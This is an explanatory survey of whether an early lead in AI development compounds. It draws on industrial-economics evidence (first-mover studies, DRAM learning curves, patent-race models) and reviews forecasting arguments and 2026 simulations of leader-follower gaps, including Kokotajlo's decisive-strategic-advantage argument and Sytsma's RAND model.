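- Scarce assets. The pioneer takes the best raw materials, locations or suppliers before anyone else arrives. A place in customers' minds can also be scarce.
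- Switching costs. Customers have trained their staff, bought accessories or signed contracts, so leaving the pioneer is expensive.

They later added network effects, which make a product such as the telephone more valuable to each user as more people use it.

Followers have advantages of their own. They can free-ride on the pioneer's spending on research and on teaching customers what the product is for, and they can wait until it is clear which design works. A change of technology can let followers enter the market, and the pioneer may be slow to respond because it has invested in old factories or does not want to undercut its own products. Digital Equipment Corporation pioneered the minicomputer and then failed when personal computers replaced minicomputers. Google entered internet search years after the pioneers and came to dominate it.

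Lieberman and Montgomery think these mechanisms protect a pioneer least where technology moves fastest, because rivals can overtake it with something newer instead of copying it. The pioneer is most at risk when customers agree on what "better" means, since a superior product can then take the whole market instead of one niche. *Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage* supports this view with data from 36 product categories. Pioneers had lower market shares and failed more often where later entrants gained most from newer technology. In the 12 categories with data on customers' preferences, pioneers did worse where buyers cared more about quality than variety.

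When a lead does last, it usually shrinks slowly. *The Impact of Leadtime and Years of Competitive Rivalry* found that in 34 categories of frequently purchased consumer goods, a longer head start gave the pioneer a larger advantage, but second entrants had eliminated it after more than two decades. The result also depends on the measure of advantage. One study of the PIMS data found that pioneers earned higher profits than followers for the first 12 to 14 years and lower profits after that.

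### Learning by doing in memory chips

Most of these products did not help their makers produce the next unit, but memory chips did in a limited sense. When a chip is new, as much as 90% of a factory's output can be defective, and with experience the rate can fall below 10%. A firm that has made more chips therefore makes them more cheaply, can sell more of them, and gains still more experience. Economists call this fall in cost "learning by doing", and it is the nearest industrial counterpart to the loop that people expect in AI research.

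Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, followed 32 firms through seven generations of DRAM, the main memory chip in computers, from 1974 to 1992. They had each firm's quarterly shipments but not its costs, so they inferred costs from prices and market shares using a standard model of competition between a few large producers. Unit cost fell by about 20% each time a firm's experience doubled.

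To find out how much of this learning reached rivals, they defined a firm's experience as its own cumulative output plus a fraction of everyone else's. They estimated this fraction at about 0.3, so a firm learned about a third as much from a chip made by a rival as from one it made itself. Firms learned as much from foreign rivals as from domestic ones. Japanese firms learned no faster than others, although many Americans at the time believed they did.

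The effect on a leader can be worked out. A 20% fall per doubling means that cost is proportional to experience raised to the power −0.32. Suppose one firm has made 80 million chips and another 20 million:

| | Leader's experience | Follower's experience | Leader's cost advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No spillover | 80 | 20 | 36% |
| Spillover of 0.3 | 80 + 0.3 × 20 = 86 | 20 + 0.3 × 80 = 44 | 19% |
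| Same, and other firms have made 200 million | 86 + 60 = 146 | 44 + 60 = 104 | 10% |

Most of what a firm learns from making an extra chip stays inside the firm, but the rest of the industry makes so many more chips than any one firm that the leader's advantage still falls by nearly three-quarters. The learning loop did not produce a monopoly, and on average 18 firms sold each type of chip.

Learning also seldom carried over from one chip generation to the next. Irwin and Klenow found an economically meaningful effect in only two of seven cases. When the industry moved from 16K to 64K chips, seven firms entered the market and five left it. Each generation lasted three to five years, and firms largely had to start over with the next.

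A leader can carry other advantages forward, though. Lieberman and Montgomery describe how Samsung later came first in one DRAM generation after another. It had little competition at the start of each, so it could charge high prices, and it spent the profits on getting to the next generation first. The learning estimates are also uncertain. *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle* used similar DRAM data, accounted for firms making several products at once, and found weaker learning.

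The most important difference between memory chips and self-improving AI would be how much one generation helps with the next. Making 16K chips rarely taught a firm to make 64K chips, but an AI system that is good at research can work directly on its successor. If this effect is strong, the leader starts each generation ahead. AI seems more likely to resemble chips in how knowledge spills over between firms, since AI developers hire from the same pool of researchers and watch one another's products closely.

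### The mechanisms applied to AI developers

The compounding argument relies on technological leadership as its mechanism, and the industrial record gives that mechanism only modest support. AI changes very rapidly, and customers largely agree that a more capable model is better, so rivals have a better chance of overtaking the leader. Rivals also learn from published research and can train on a leader's outputs, which makes imitation cheaper. Secrecy about methods should slow imitation, but the firms Mansfield studied also wanted to keep secrets, and the details of their products became known within about a year.

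Scarce assets matter more, because advanced chips, the factories that make them and the power to run them are all limited, and a developer that reserves them years ahead leaves less for everyone else. But the firm that can pay for them need not be the one that moved first. Golder and Tellis attribute the success of early leaders partly to their willingness to commit large resources to a market that another firm had opened. A wealthy follower could do the same in AI.

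Switching costs for AI models look low at first sight. Most models take requests and answer in ordinary language, so a business can send the same task to two developers' models and compare the results. Network effects also look weak, since a chatbot does not give someone better answers just because their friends use it too.

### The case for lock-in

The comparison with petrol may already be out of date for agents. An agent that has worked for a company for a year may have access to its files, hold notes on past projects and run inside software that engineers wrote around the way it works. The company's staff have learned what to delegate to it, and its security team has approved it. Lieberman and Montgomery list each of these as a source of switching costs in other industries: training, accessories such as software, approval of suppliers, and what buyers learn about a product as they use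 it.

Research on network effects also offers some support for a lasting lead. Lieberman and Montgomery report a study in which these effects helped pioneers survive when each firm's new products worked with its old ones but not with its rivals' products. AI agents could meet these conditions if a developer's next model inherits its customers' notes, tools and permissions while a competitor's model has to start without them. In another study, of 45 office products and consumer durables, network effects generally shortened pioneers' survival but lengthened it for more radical and more technologically intense products, which arguably include AI.

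Besides keeping customers from leaving, this kind of lock-in could indirectly speed up research, because steady revenue pays for compute, much as Samsung's profits paid for its next generation of chips. A forecaster who finds this plausible would expect to see lock-in first in how often large customers change suppliers after a rival releases a better model.

### Market share and capability

Almost all of these studies measure sales. A firm can have the best technology and a small market share, or the largest share and an ageing product, so an 11% chance of still leading in sales can't be used as the chance of still having the most capable system. Capability is the important measure in a self-improvement race, because a better system does better research whether or not anyone buys it.

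Mansfield's figures also measure the speed of leaks in calendar time. A leak that took a year was fast in industries where a product sold for decades. If a leader's AI systems doubled in capability every three months, however, a rival working from year-old information would be copying a system with one-sixteenth the capability of the current one. The figures therefore support the claim that rivals learn the leader's methods, but they don't show whether those methods will still be useful by then.

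The studies also use the product market as their unit of analysis. Golder and Tellis define the pioneer as the first firm to sell a product, as distinct from the "product pioneer", the first to build a working model. The difference was usually small for dishwashers and diapers. But an AI developer could keep its strongest system for its own research and sell only a weaker one. Data collected this way would then give the wrong date for the start of its lead or miss the lead altogether.

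## Theory: when a lead grows and when it shrinks

History cannot show what self-improvement would do to a lead, but theoretical models can show what would follow from stated assumptions. Since the 1980s, economists have studied races in which two firms decide how hard to work as the gap between them changes. AI forecasters have asked how the gap changes when the technology also does the research.

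### When a small lead makes the rival give up

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) examines when two firms would both race for a patent and when one would drop out. In the paper's simplest model, one firm starts slightly earlier than the other, and the first to make a discovery wins the prize. Research costs the same every month, and a firm's chance of success each month rises with the time it has already spent on the problem. The research would be profitable for one firm alone, but if two firms started together and both continued until one succeeded, both would lose money on average.

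The later firm drops out at once, however small the head start. Once a firm has done enough research, its chance of success is so good that continuing is profitable even against an active rival. The earlier firm reaches that point first, and after that nothing the later firm does can drive it out. The later firm would then lose money by continuing and would have to leave, and because it can foresee this, it never starts.

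A follower with no hope of becoming the favourite gives up, even though discovery is partly luck and it might have won. Fudenberg and colleagues use the term leapfrogging for a follower becoming the favourite. This can happen when research has stages, because a lucky follower may make a preliminary invention while the leader is still looking for it, and the former leader may then drop out. It can also happen when firms cannot see each other's current work.

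In the model of hidden work, a firm can advance one step a month cheaply or two steps at more than twice the cost, and it learns what its rival did only when the month is over. Say that the prize is worth 100, one step costs 5, two steps cost 15, and the leader is three steps from the discovery. The formulas then give this behaviour:

| Follower's position | What the follower does | What the leader does |
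|---|---|---|
| Level | Takes two steps | Takes two steps |
| One step behind | Gives up (89%) or takes two steps (11%) | Takes two steps (57%) or one (43%) |
| Two or more steps behind | Gives up | Takes one step at a time |

When the firms are one step apart, they randomise because a predictable rival is easy to exploit. If the leader always took one step, the follower would take two and draw level. If the leader always took two, the follower would give up, and the leader would have wasted the extra money.

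A follower can make up only one step before the leader notices, so a follower two steps behind has no hope and gives up. If firms learned of each other's work twice as quickly, the follower would give up at half the distance, and if they learned of it instantly, any lead would end the race. A larger prize makes the firms compete harder when they are level or one step apart, but it does not make a follower two steps behind rejoin the race.

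AI developers can hide their internal systems for a while, which in this theory helps keep followers in the race. A more important difference is that, in the theory, the follower quits only if two firms cannot both make money. If second place is profitable, the follower does best to continue whatever the leader does. Several AI developers already sell similar models, and a government that fears a rival state may pay for a programme that never makes a profit. Giving up is therefore more plausible for a small company than for a rich one or a state.

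A leader whose rival has given up can slow down, as the last row of the table shows. Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, found that the eventual winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival, and that competition affects it, if at all, only in the first stage. A leader may therefore slow down because its lead is safe rather than because it is complacent.

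### When followers try hardest

If progress is uncertain, a follower may stay in the race but work less hard than the leader. Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, modeled such a race and found that the leader makes more effort and that efforts rise as the gap narrows. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, found the same pattern in a two-stage patent race, where the leader does more research and both firms do more if the follower catches up.

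In the unpublished paper *A Theory of Rivalry*, Rasmusen (1989) calls the issue the Avis Question, after the car-rental company that advertised that it tried harder because it was only number two. In his model, two rivals compete over a fixed total. They work hardest when they are level, because each can then either move ahead or fall behind.

An example with invented numbers shows why this discourages the follower. A leader earns 10 a month, a follower earns nothing, and level rivals earn 5 each. Effort costs each competitor 3 a month when they are level and 1 when one is ahead. After paying for effort, the leader has 9, a level rival has 2, and the follower has −1. The leader would lose 7 if it were caught, but the follower would gain only 3 by catching up, because it would then have to spend more on effort.

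The difference between the leader's and the follower's effort disappears in the last period of Rasmusen's model, when neither has a later fight to avoid. If AI developers expected full automation of research to settle their race, a follower should therefore work hardest relative to the leader shortly before that point.

A follower can also gamble on a different method. In *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral, 2000), each firm has a fixed budget and chooses which of two methods to try. If both firms try the same method, both succeed or both fail, and the gap stays the same. A follower therefore prefers a different method, even a slightly worse one, while the leader prefers to imitate the follower. If the leader's method works 50% of the time and the follower's works 45% of the time, the gap narrows with probability 0.45 × 0.50 = 22.5% and widens with probability 0.50 ×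 0.55 = 27.5%. Choosing a different method gives the follower a chance to catch up, though on average it falls further behind.

Cabral proves this only for two firms and suspects that races with more firms work differently. A leader in AI can't imitate all its rivals at once, so it is more likely to be overtaken when several followers pursue different methods than when it has only one follower. In *Hail Mary Pass* (2023), a follower that is not far behind stays in the contest because a risky move might bring it level. As the risk in that move shrinks towards zero, a tiny lead is again enough to drive the follower out.

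### When leaders pull away

Economists call it "increasing dominance" when a leader tends to extend its lead. Budd, Harris and Vickers (1993), in *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly*, found that the gap between two firms tends to move in whichever direction raises their combined payoff.

Profits alone can illustrate the result. Suppose a firm that is far ahead earns 100 while its rival earns nothing, and two equal firms earn 30 each because they undercut each other's prices. The leader loses 70 if the follower catches up, but the follower gains only 30, so the leader works harder and the gap tends to grow. If two equal firms could instead earn 60 each, perhaps by serving different customers, the leader would lose 40 and the follower would gain 60, so the gap would tend to close.

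Payoffs include the cost of effort, so the expensive fight in Rasmusen's model helps the leader in the same way as price cuts do. The result is only a tendency. In numerical simulations, Budd and colleagues found that the follower could work harder even when every other effect favoured the leader, because the firms' efforts and market structure can reinforce each other.

For AI, the strength of this tendency probably depends on how much a second strong developer would reduce the industry's total profit. If customers buy the most capable model, or the cheaper of two equal ones, price competition between equally capable developers would greatly reduce their profits, so a leader would have good reason to outspend its rivals. If developers specialise, a leader would lose less when a rival caught up and would have less reason to outspend it.

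Experience can also favour the leader. *The Learning Curve, Market Dominance, and Predatory Pricing* (Cabral and Riordan, 1994) models two firms whose costs fall as they sell more, and derives conditions under which dominance reinforces itself. When it does, the learning curve leaves the firms worse off, presumably because they give up profit to win early sales. Memory-chip makers also learned from experience, but no monopoly followed, in part because much of what one firm learned reached its rivals.

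In all these models, people decide how much to spend or what to try, and the leader's product does none of the research. If the product helps with the research that improves it, the size of the gap changes even if both developers spend the same.

### A fixed lead in time

A follower that moves along the same growth path as the leader, six months later, always stays six months behind. The ratio between their capabilities depends on how much a developer improves in six months. If capability doubles at a steady rate, the ratio is 2 raised to the power of the lead divided by the doubling time:

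| Capability doubles every | Leader's advantage from a six-month lead |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 times |
| 6 months | 2 times |
| 3 months | 4 times |
| 1 month | 64 times |
| Half a month | 4,096 times |

Coefficient Giving, a grant-making organisation, compares the effect to cyclists in the Tour de France. When riders go downhill, a 30-second gap between them becomes a longer distance, even if they pedal equally hard.

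If the doubling time and the follower's delay both stay the same, so does the ratio. A growing ratio therefore means that progress is accelerating or that the follower is falling further behind in time. To tell which, a forecaster needs the dates when each developer reached the same level.

### Why the threshold is r = 1

Automated research accelerates progress only if the returns to research, r, are above 1. This threshold follows from the definition of r, by which software efficiency (how much useful AI work a developer gets from a given amount of compute) is proportional to cumulative research effort raised to the power r.

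Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, each doubling of efficiency has two effects:

- The next doubling needs more research. Cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r) for each doubling, so the effort needed for each doubling is 2^(1/r) times what the previous one needed.
- Research goes twice as fast, because the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers.

Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 times as long as the one before. At r = 1 this factor is exactly 1, because the next doubling needs twice the work and the work gets done twice as fast. Here are the times if the first doubling takes six months:

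| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 2 | 6 months | 4.2 months | 3.0 months | 2.1 months |

At r = 2 the times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to only about 20.5 months, so in the equations efficiency becomes infinite after that time. No real system would get that far, but growth of this kind would continue until some limit outside the equations stopped it.

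Davidson and Houlden's 2025 paper for the research organisation Forethought, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, derives a similar loop from a standard economic growth model in which ideas become harder to find. It also allows for diminishing returns to parallel work, since doubling the number of researchers rarely doubles progress. If doubling the number of AI researchers multiplied effective research by only 1.6, r as defined here would have to exceed about 1.5 for progress to accelerate. Estimating r requires data on past software progress.

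### What r does to a six-month lead

The same equations show what happens when the leader automates its research and a follower does so six months later, at the same level and with the same compute. The table gives the leader's capability as a multiple of the follower's, again with a first doubling that takes six months:

| Months since the leader automated | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
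| 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 12 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.9 |
| 18 | 1.3 | 2 | 12 |
| 20 | 1.3 | 2 | 180 |

In every cell the clock-time lead is six months. With r below 1 the ratio drifts back towards 1, and with r above 1 it grows without bound as the leader approaches the limit date. But software efficiency must have a ceiling, and Davidson and Houlden include the distance to it as a parameter. If both developers stop at the same ceiling, the follower arrives six months after the leader and the ratio returns to 1. The leader's advantage would be enormous but would last only months, unless it used that time to stop the follower or gain another advantage.

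In this model, a difference in compute can create a lead even if both developers automate on the same day at the same level. If the follower has half as much compute, each doubling takes it twice as long. With r = 2, the leader reaches the limit date after about 20 months and the follower after about 41, so the clock-time lead grows from zero to about 20 months.

Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* (Forethought, 2025) applies the arithmetic of acceleration to whole economies. If countries grow exponentially at the same rate, an economy eight times the size of another stays eight times the size. But AI that could replace workers might let a country turn output into more labour and labour into more output, so that larger economies grow faster. On one such path, a country that starts at twice the size of its rival, and whose limit date is 10 years away, is 3 times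 the rival's size after five years and 11 times after nine, while its lead in time stays at 10 years.

Davidson raises objections to his own argument. Countries trade, so the relevant unit is a trading bloc, and the United States, at about a quarter of world output, could not outgrow a bloc of everyone else because a leader would first need more than half of world output. Followers can also copy technologies that the leader had to discover, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. He finds copying the most convincing objection, and tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the world only with a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading.

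### Kokotajlo's argument of 2019

Copying is also the point at which a well-known argument for decisive leads broke down. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, assumed a gradual transition, "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster", a description he took from Paul Christiano. Many people thought that in such a world no single project could get far enough ahead to dominate. Kokotajlo put the chance that one could at 30% or more, by an argument with four premises:

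1. A lead of 30 years used to be enough. On several occasions in the past 300 years, he argued, the strongest state could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. The best warships of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860.
2. The required lead shrinks as progress speeds up. If progress is 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 3 to 0.3 years is worth as much as 30 years used to be.
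3. Leads of that length are fairly common. Kokotajlo thought that a gap of about a year was normal between technology projects.
4. The leader can keep its lead for several years by hoarding what it discovers.

His conclusion is about ability, since a project might be able to take over the world and choose not to.

He supported the premise about hoarding with a toy model. Each project uses all public discoveries plus its own secret ones, so the project with the largest secret stock has the most to work with. It does not have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined, which critics had said a dominant project must do. He also expected leaks and spying to continue at roughly their present pace, because they depend on people. He thought investors could support a leader for years without sales. DeepMind, a laboratory owned by Google's parent company, was then losing about a billion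 dollars a year.

The evidence for the premises was uneven. The claim about 30-year leads rests on imagined wars between armies of different periods, and Kokotajlo noted that he was no historian. He also made an arithmetic slip. In his example the leader's advantage narrows to six months, which he equated with 15 to 150 years of industrial-era progress, but at 10 to 100 times the speed, six months amounts to 5 to 50 years of progress. Reaching 30 years would require a 60-fold speed-up, so his example works only towards the fast end of his range.

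### The mistake: ideas and time

Kokotajlo realised a few months later that the premise about keeping the lead was wrong, and withdrew the original argument. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. In his toy model, the leader's advantage in secret ideas grows, but the follower is speeding up too, so it needs less and less time to work through a given number of ideas.

If every project hoards everything, the two effects cancel. Kokotajlo compares this to identical cars that enter a motorway ramp three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the gap in time stays at three seconds. If nine-tenths of the leader's new ideas are public, it is as though a strong wind were pushing both cars. The distance still grows slightly, but the gap in time shrinks greatly.

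The shrinking is easy to reproduce with invented numbers. The leader begins 300 ideas ahead and gains 100 ideas a year, 90 of them public. The follower gains the same 90 and finds 8 of its own. Then all research becomes ten times faster:

| | Before the speed-up | Just after it | One year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's new ideas per year | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Follower's new ideas per year | 98 | 980 | 980 |
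| Lead in ideas | 300 | 300 | 320 |
| Clock-time lead | 37 months | 3.7 months | 3.9 months |

The leader has lost nine-tenths of its lead in time, even though it made no mistakes and its lead in ideas grew. It would need to be almost 3,000 ideas ahead to restore a three-year lead. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead through such a transition would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

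He still accepts the other premises, that a 30-year lead would once have been decisive, that the required lead shrinks as progress speeds up, and that leads of 0.3 to 3 years are common, although he says he has thought about these claims without investigating them in detail. He also thinks the conclusion could still hold if research were concentrated. If a single company did about 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a transition lasting several years, that would probably be enough for a decisive advantage.

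One reader replied that a decisive advantage may depend on ideas, in which case a shrinking lead in clock time might not matter. Kokotajlo answered "maybe". The reader is partly right, because the premise that faster progress shrinks the required lead already measures leads in ideas. Thirty years of progress at the old speed produce as many ideas as one year at thirty times that speed. A project that starts a year ahead leads by one old year's worth of ideas, and that lead must grow thirtyfold to become decisive. If both projects keep all their ideas private and research speeds up thirtyfold, a constant one-year lead will contain thirty times as many ideas. If most ideas are public, the lead in ideas grows much less. The outcome therefore depends on how much of the leader's progress stays private, and for how long.

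### How fast a follower can copy

Kokotajlo and Davidson returned to the speed of copying in the comments on Davidson's essay, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*. Kokotajlo still thought diffusion happens at a human pace. Engineers who buy a leader's new product have to take it apart, work out how it was made and set up their own production. If the leader is progressing at 100 times normal speed, its product will be obsolete before they finish. Like Bostrom, he expected leaks to stop once AI systems did the sensitive work.

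Davidson replied that copying should speed up as much as inventing, because AI would do both and a copier starts with more clues. He agreed that there would be less spying, but thought that leaders reveal more by selling and publishing. His example is OpenAI's announcement of o1, which included a graph showing that the model performed better with more computing at the time of use. That alone made similar systems much easier to reproduce.

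Kokotajlo and Davidson had been imagining different followers. Kokotajlo had in mind a country with only human engineers, and Davidson one with AI systems somewhat worse than the leader's. Kokotajlo expected a follower whose AI is six months behind to copy faster than followers do today, but more slowly than the leader does its own research. Davidson estimated that in a very fast takeoff, six months could mean a factor of about a million in effective compute, which is compute adjusted for better software. He compared that to having 1,000 times as many researchers, each much smarter and thinking four times faster. A factor of a million in six months is a doubling every nine days, and he accepted that at that speed a follower with the weaker AI might well copy too slowly to catch up.

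They still disagreed about what happens afterwards. Davidson expected followers to have roughly equal AI once software progress ran out, which would leave them time to catch up if building new factories and robots took many years. Kokotajlo expected the software and industrial phases to overlap, so that a leader six months ahead would already control more than half of the useful economy when its rivals' AI caught up. The dispute depends partly on how quickly physical industry can grow, which r does not measure.

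### Building on the leader's model

A follower may not need to copy the leader's methods if it can use the leader's model. The researcher Parker Whitfill raised this objection to the common claim that self-improvement will lock in the lead of today's developers. If a leader uses each of its models to build the next one and then sells access to the latest, a fast follower can use that model to build the following generation without having paid to develop the earlier ones, and could even take the lead. To prevent this, the leader would have to stop its model from helping competitors, and Whitfill asks whether anyone has shown that this is legally or technically possible.

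If a follower can always rent a model three months behind the leader's best internal one, its research tools are never more than three months behind, however weak its own models are. It still has to pay for access and find the compute for experiments and training. But a leader that releases every model as soon as it is ready gets no lasting advantage from having models that are better at AI research, which is the advantage the compounding argument relies on.

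The usual reply is that leaders will keep their best models to themselves. They could release weaker general models, strong but narrow ones, or only the products their AI systems make. They could also limit how much outside customers use a model. OpenAI already hides the full reasoning of its reasoning models so that competitors cannot train on it, and it claims that the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained on outputs from OpenAI's models.

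Withholding also becomes more valuable as progress speeds up. Keeping a model internal for three months gives a leader a 1.4-fold advantage if capability doubles every six months, and an eightfold advantage if it doubles every month. But the leader gives up revenue that it might otherwise spend on compute. Withholding fails if the follower steals the model, or if another developer sells access to a nearly equal model.

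## Simulations of a leader and a follower

Two models from 2026 simulate a leader and a follower over time, using numerical values for acceleration and copying. Sytsma, whose RAND report introduced the term decisive economic advantage, simulates two competing economies over 20 years, and in about half of the runs the leader becomes a hundred times richer than the follower. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates that a follower needs about a year to catch a leader that has stopped. Both results depend heavily on how much of the leader's progress reaches the follower, and neither author had data on that.

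### Gaps in technology, deployment and hardware

Sytsma's model has a leading bloc and a following bloc, each producing goods with capital and labour. AI can do any job that people can, so more AI means more labour. The model tracks the technology gap Δx (how good the leader's AI is compared with the follower's), the deployment gap Δz (how much more widely the leader's economy uses AI) and the hardware gap Δh (how much more computing infrastructure the leader has). Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio, so 0 means equality and 1 means the leader is ahead by a factor of about 2.7.

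| Gap | Change per year |
|---|---|
| Technology | φ + λx·Δx + β·(Δz or Δh, whichever is smaller) |
| Deployment | ξ + ρ·Δx + λz·Δz − τ·(Δz − Δh, if positive) |
| Hardware | ψ + μ·Δy + λh·Δh |

The constants φ, ξ and ψ represent the head start, which widens the gaps for 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and then fades. Each λ sets how the size of a gap affects its growth. At λx = −0.14, copying and catching up halve the technology gap in about five years. At +0.14, the gap grows faster as it gets larger and doubles in about five years.

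The other terms connect the gaps. A bloc that uses more AI learns from the experience (β), as memory-chip makers did, and better AI leads to wider use (ρ). τ pulls deployment back when it outgrows hardware. μ measures how strongly a lead in income, Δy, speeds up the growth of the hardware lead.

The income gap also depends on how fast ordinary capital, such as buildings and machines, adjusts. If it adjusts fast, a combined lead of 7.4 times in technology and deployment makes the leader 7.4 times richer. If it adjusts slowly, the same lead makes the leader only about 4 times richer at first, and the gap widens to 7.4 times over years of investment.

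### When a gap keeps growing

Once the head start has faded, the gaps either shrink towards zero or grow without limit. Sytsma derives the conditions for growth and names a route for each:

- Intelligence explosion: λx is above 0, so a lead in technology widens itself. With the values that Sytsma allows for the other terms, this is always enough.
- Deployment flywheel: β·ρ is greater than λx·λz. Use improves the technology and better technology spreads use, faster than copying and saturation close the gaps. The technology itself may diffuse to the follower.
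- Hardware reinvestment: β·μ is greater than λx·(λh + μ). This condition applies when hardware limits deployment. The leader spends its extra income on hardware, which allows more deployment, more learning and more income.

In one of Sytsma's illustrative cases, all three λ terms are −0.15, β is 0.2, ρ is 0.4 and μ is 0.05. With unlimited hardware the flywheel would turn, because 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 exceeds 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225. But deployment soon reaches the hardware limit, where 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 is less than 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.015, so the gaps shrink. If the leader reinvested more, with μ at 0.08, then 0.016 would exceed 0.0105, so the gaps would grow and the hardware shortage would protect the lead.

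A shrinking gap can still last a long time. With μ at 0.05, the gaps in this example eventually shrink by about 2% a year, so half of the lead would remain after 30 years. A forecaster using this example would predict that the leader will still be ahead in ten years, even though the case counts as convergence in the model.

### What the simulations produced

Sytsma drew 4,000 sets of parameters at random, 500 for each combination of head start and capital speed, with every value in a parameter's range equally likely. The benchmark for an extreme outcome was a hundredfold income gap within 20 years, which requires the leader's economy to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's.

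| Head start | Capital adjusts | Gaps shrink | Gaps grow, income gap below 100-fold | Income gap reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| 3 months | Slowly | 24% | 38% | 39% |
| 6 months | Fast | 20% | 27% | 53% |
| 6 months | Slowly | 22% | 33% | 45% |
| 12 months | Fast | 21% | 23% | 57% |
| 12 months | Slowly | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| 24 months | Fast | 22% | 16% | 62% |
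| 24 months | Slowly | 20% | 21% | 58% |

Many of the leads in the middle group were small. After 20 years, the leader in those runs was on average only about 30% richer than the follower.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96%) had a positive λx. Hardware reinvestment caused the gap in 80 of the other 82 runs, and the deployment flywheel in only 2, because deployment usually hit the hardware limit first. Sytsma's summary of the report gives a median time to the hundredfold gap of about 10 years with self-reinforcing technology and 14.5 years without it.

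A longer head start made the extreme outcome more common but hardly changed how often the gaps grew. The share of runs with shrinking gaps stayed between 20% and 24%, and with 500 runs per row, chance moves such a share by about 2 points. The share barely changed because the equations are linear. Doubling the initial gaps doubles the logarithm of the income gap at every later date but cannot turn a shrinking gap into a growing one. The simulations are therefore not evidence that a small lead in AI is as likely to grow as a large one. Sytsma notes that if catching up became easier as the gap widened, gaps that would otherwise grow without limit would level off at a very large size.

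Sytsma also let the follower respond once the leader was five times richer. The stronger of the two policies restricted the leader's access to advanced chips and slowed its hardware construction. At its most forceful, it prevented the hundredfold gap in 93% of the runs without self-reinforcing technology, but in only 12% of the runs with it. In the rest of the runs with self-reinforcing technology, it delayed the gap by little more than a year. Acting earlier helped in both groups.

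Sytsma's model tracks the ratios between the blocs, not how fast each one grows, so even a hundredfold gap does not determine how far ahead the leader is in time.

### How the assumed ranges produce the result

The parameter λx determines most outcomes, and Sytsma drew it uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50. Positive values make up 62.5% of that range, so that share of the draws diverges by assumption.

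The ranges also determine most of the rest. If hardware limits deployment, as it usually does in the simulations, Sytsma's ranges for β, μ, λh and λx imply that the reinvestment condition holds in about 47% of the draws with a negative λx. The other 53% converge, and 53% of 37.5% is 20%, which matches the simulated share without using any simulation.

Much therefore depends on how Sytsma chose the ends of the range for λx. The upper end is a product of four numbers:

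| Factor | Meaning | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | Yearly growth of software efficiency, in logarithms, if it doubles every six months | Eth and Davidson's estimate |
| 3 | Extra speed from automated research, if progress becomes four times as fast | Chosen from Eth and Davidson's range of three to six times as fast |
| 0.5 | Share of software progress that counts towards technology in the model | Assumed, with some support from estimates that algorithms supply 40–60% of AI progress |
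| 0.25 | Share of the speed-up that stays with the leader after copying | Assumed |

The product is 0.525, which Sytsma rounds down to 0.5. The least supported factor, 0.25, is a direct assumption about how much of a lead survives diffusion. If a tenth of the speed-up stayed with the leader, the upper end would be 0.21 and 41% of draws would be positive. If half stayed, the upper end would be 1.05 and 78% of draws would be positive.

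There is also a problem with units. The four factors give a constant amount per year by which a leader with faster research pulls away. In the equations, however, λx multiplies the existing gap, so the leader pulls away faster as the gap grows. A leader that starts 65% ahead has a gap of 0.5 in natural logarithms. If it gains a constant 0.5 a year, it is about 20 times ahead after five years. If the gap grows in proportion to itself with λx = 0.5, the leader is about 440 times ahead. Estimates of how much automation speeds up research support the constant gain, but they do not show that the gain grows with the gap.

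The lower end, −0.30, comes from research on how quickly ordinary companies' knowledge goes out of date, where the standard assumption is 15% a year. At −0.30, a technology gap halves in 2.3 years. Followers in AI may catch up much faster, and a range that allowed for this would extend below −0.30.

Using a uniform distribution here means assuming that +0.4 is as likely as −0.1, so it is not a neutral way to express ignorance. The assumption also depends on which quantity is uniform. Slightly more than half of the negative draws have halving times between 2.3 and 5 years, and the rest are spread over all longer halving times. A modeller who drew the halving time uniformly between 2 and 50 years would get a very different mix.

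Sytsma calls the results "structural dynamics rather than calibrated forecasts", so the shares in the simulations are not probabilities. A forecaster can still use the runs by supplying a probability for the decisive assumption. About 2,500 of the 4,000 draws should have had a positive λx, and 1,942 of those reached a hundredfold gap, or 78%. Among the other 1,500 or so, 82 did, or about 5%. Weighting the two rates gives:

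| Chance that a technology gap widens itself | Chance of a hundredfold gap within 20 years |
|---|---|
| 62.5% (Sytsma's range) | 51% |
| 50% | 42% |
| 25% | 24% |
| 10% | 13% |
| 0% | 5% |

These figures still depend on the other ranges. They also assume that λx stays constant for 20 years, but self-reinforcement from better software would weaken as software approached its ceiling.

### How long a halted leader stays ahead

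Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a model to find out how long an agreement to pause AI development could hold. That requires calculating how soon the follower would catch up if the leader stopped. In the model, capability runs from 0, for AI that automates software engineering, to 1, for AI that surpasses top human experts in every field. At full speed, the leader goes from 0 to 1 in 18 months.

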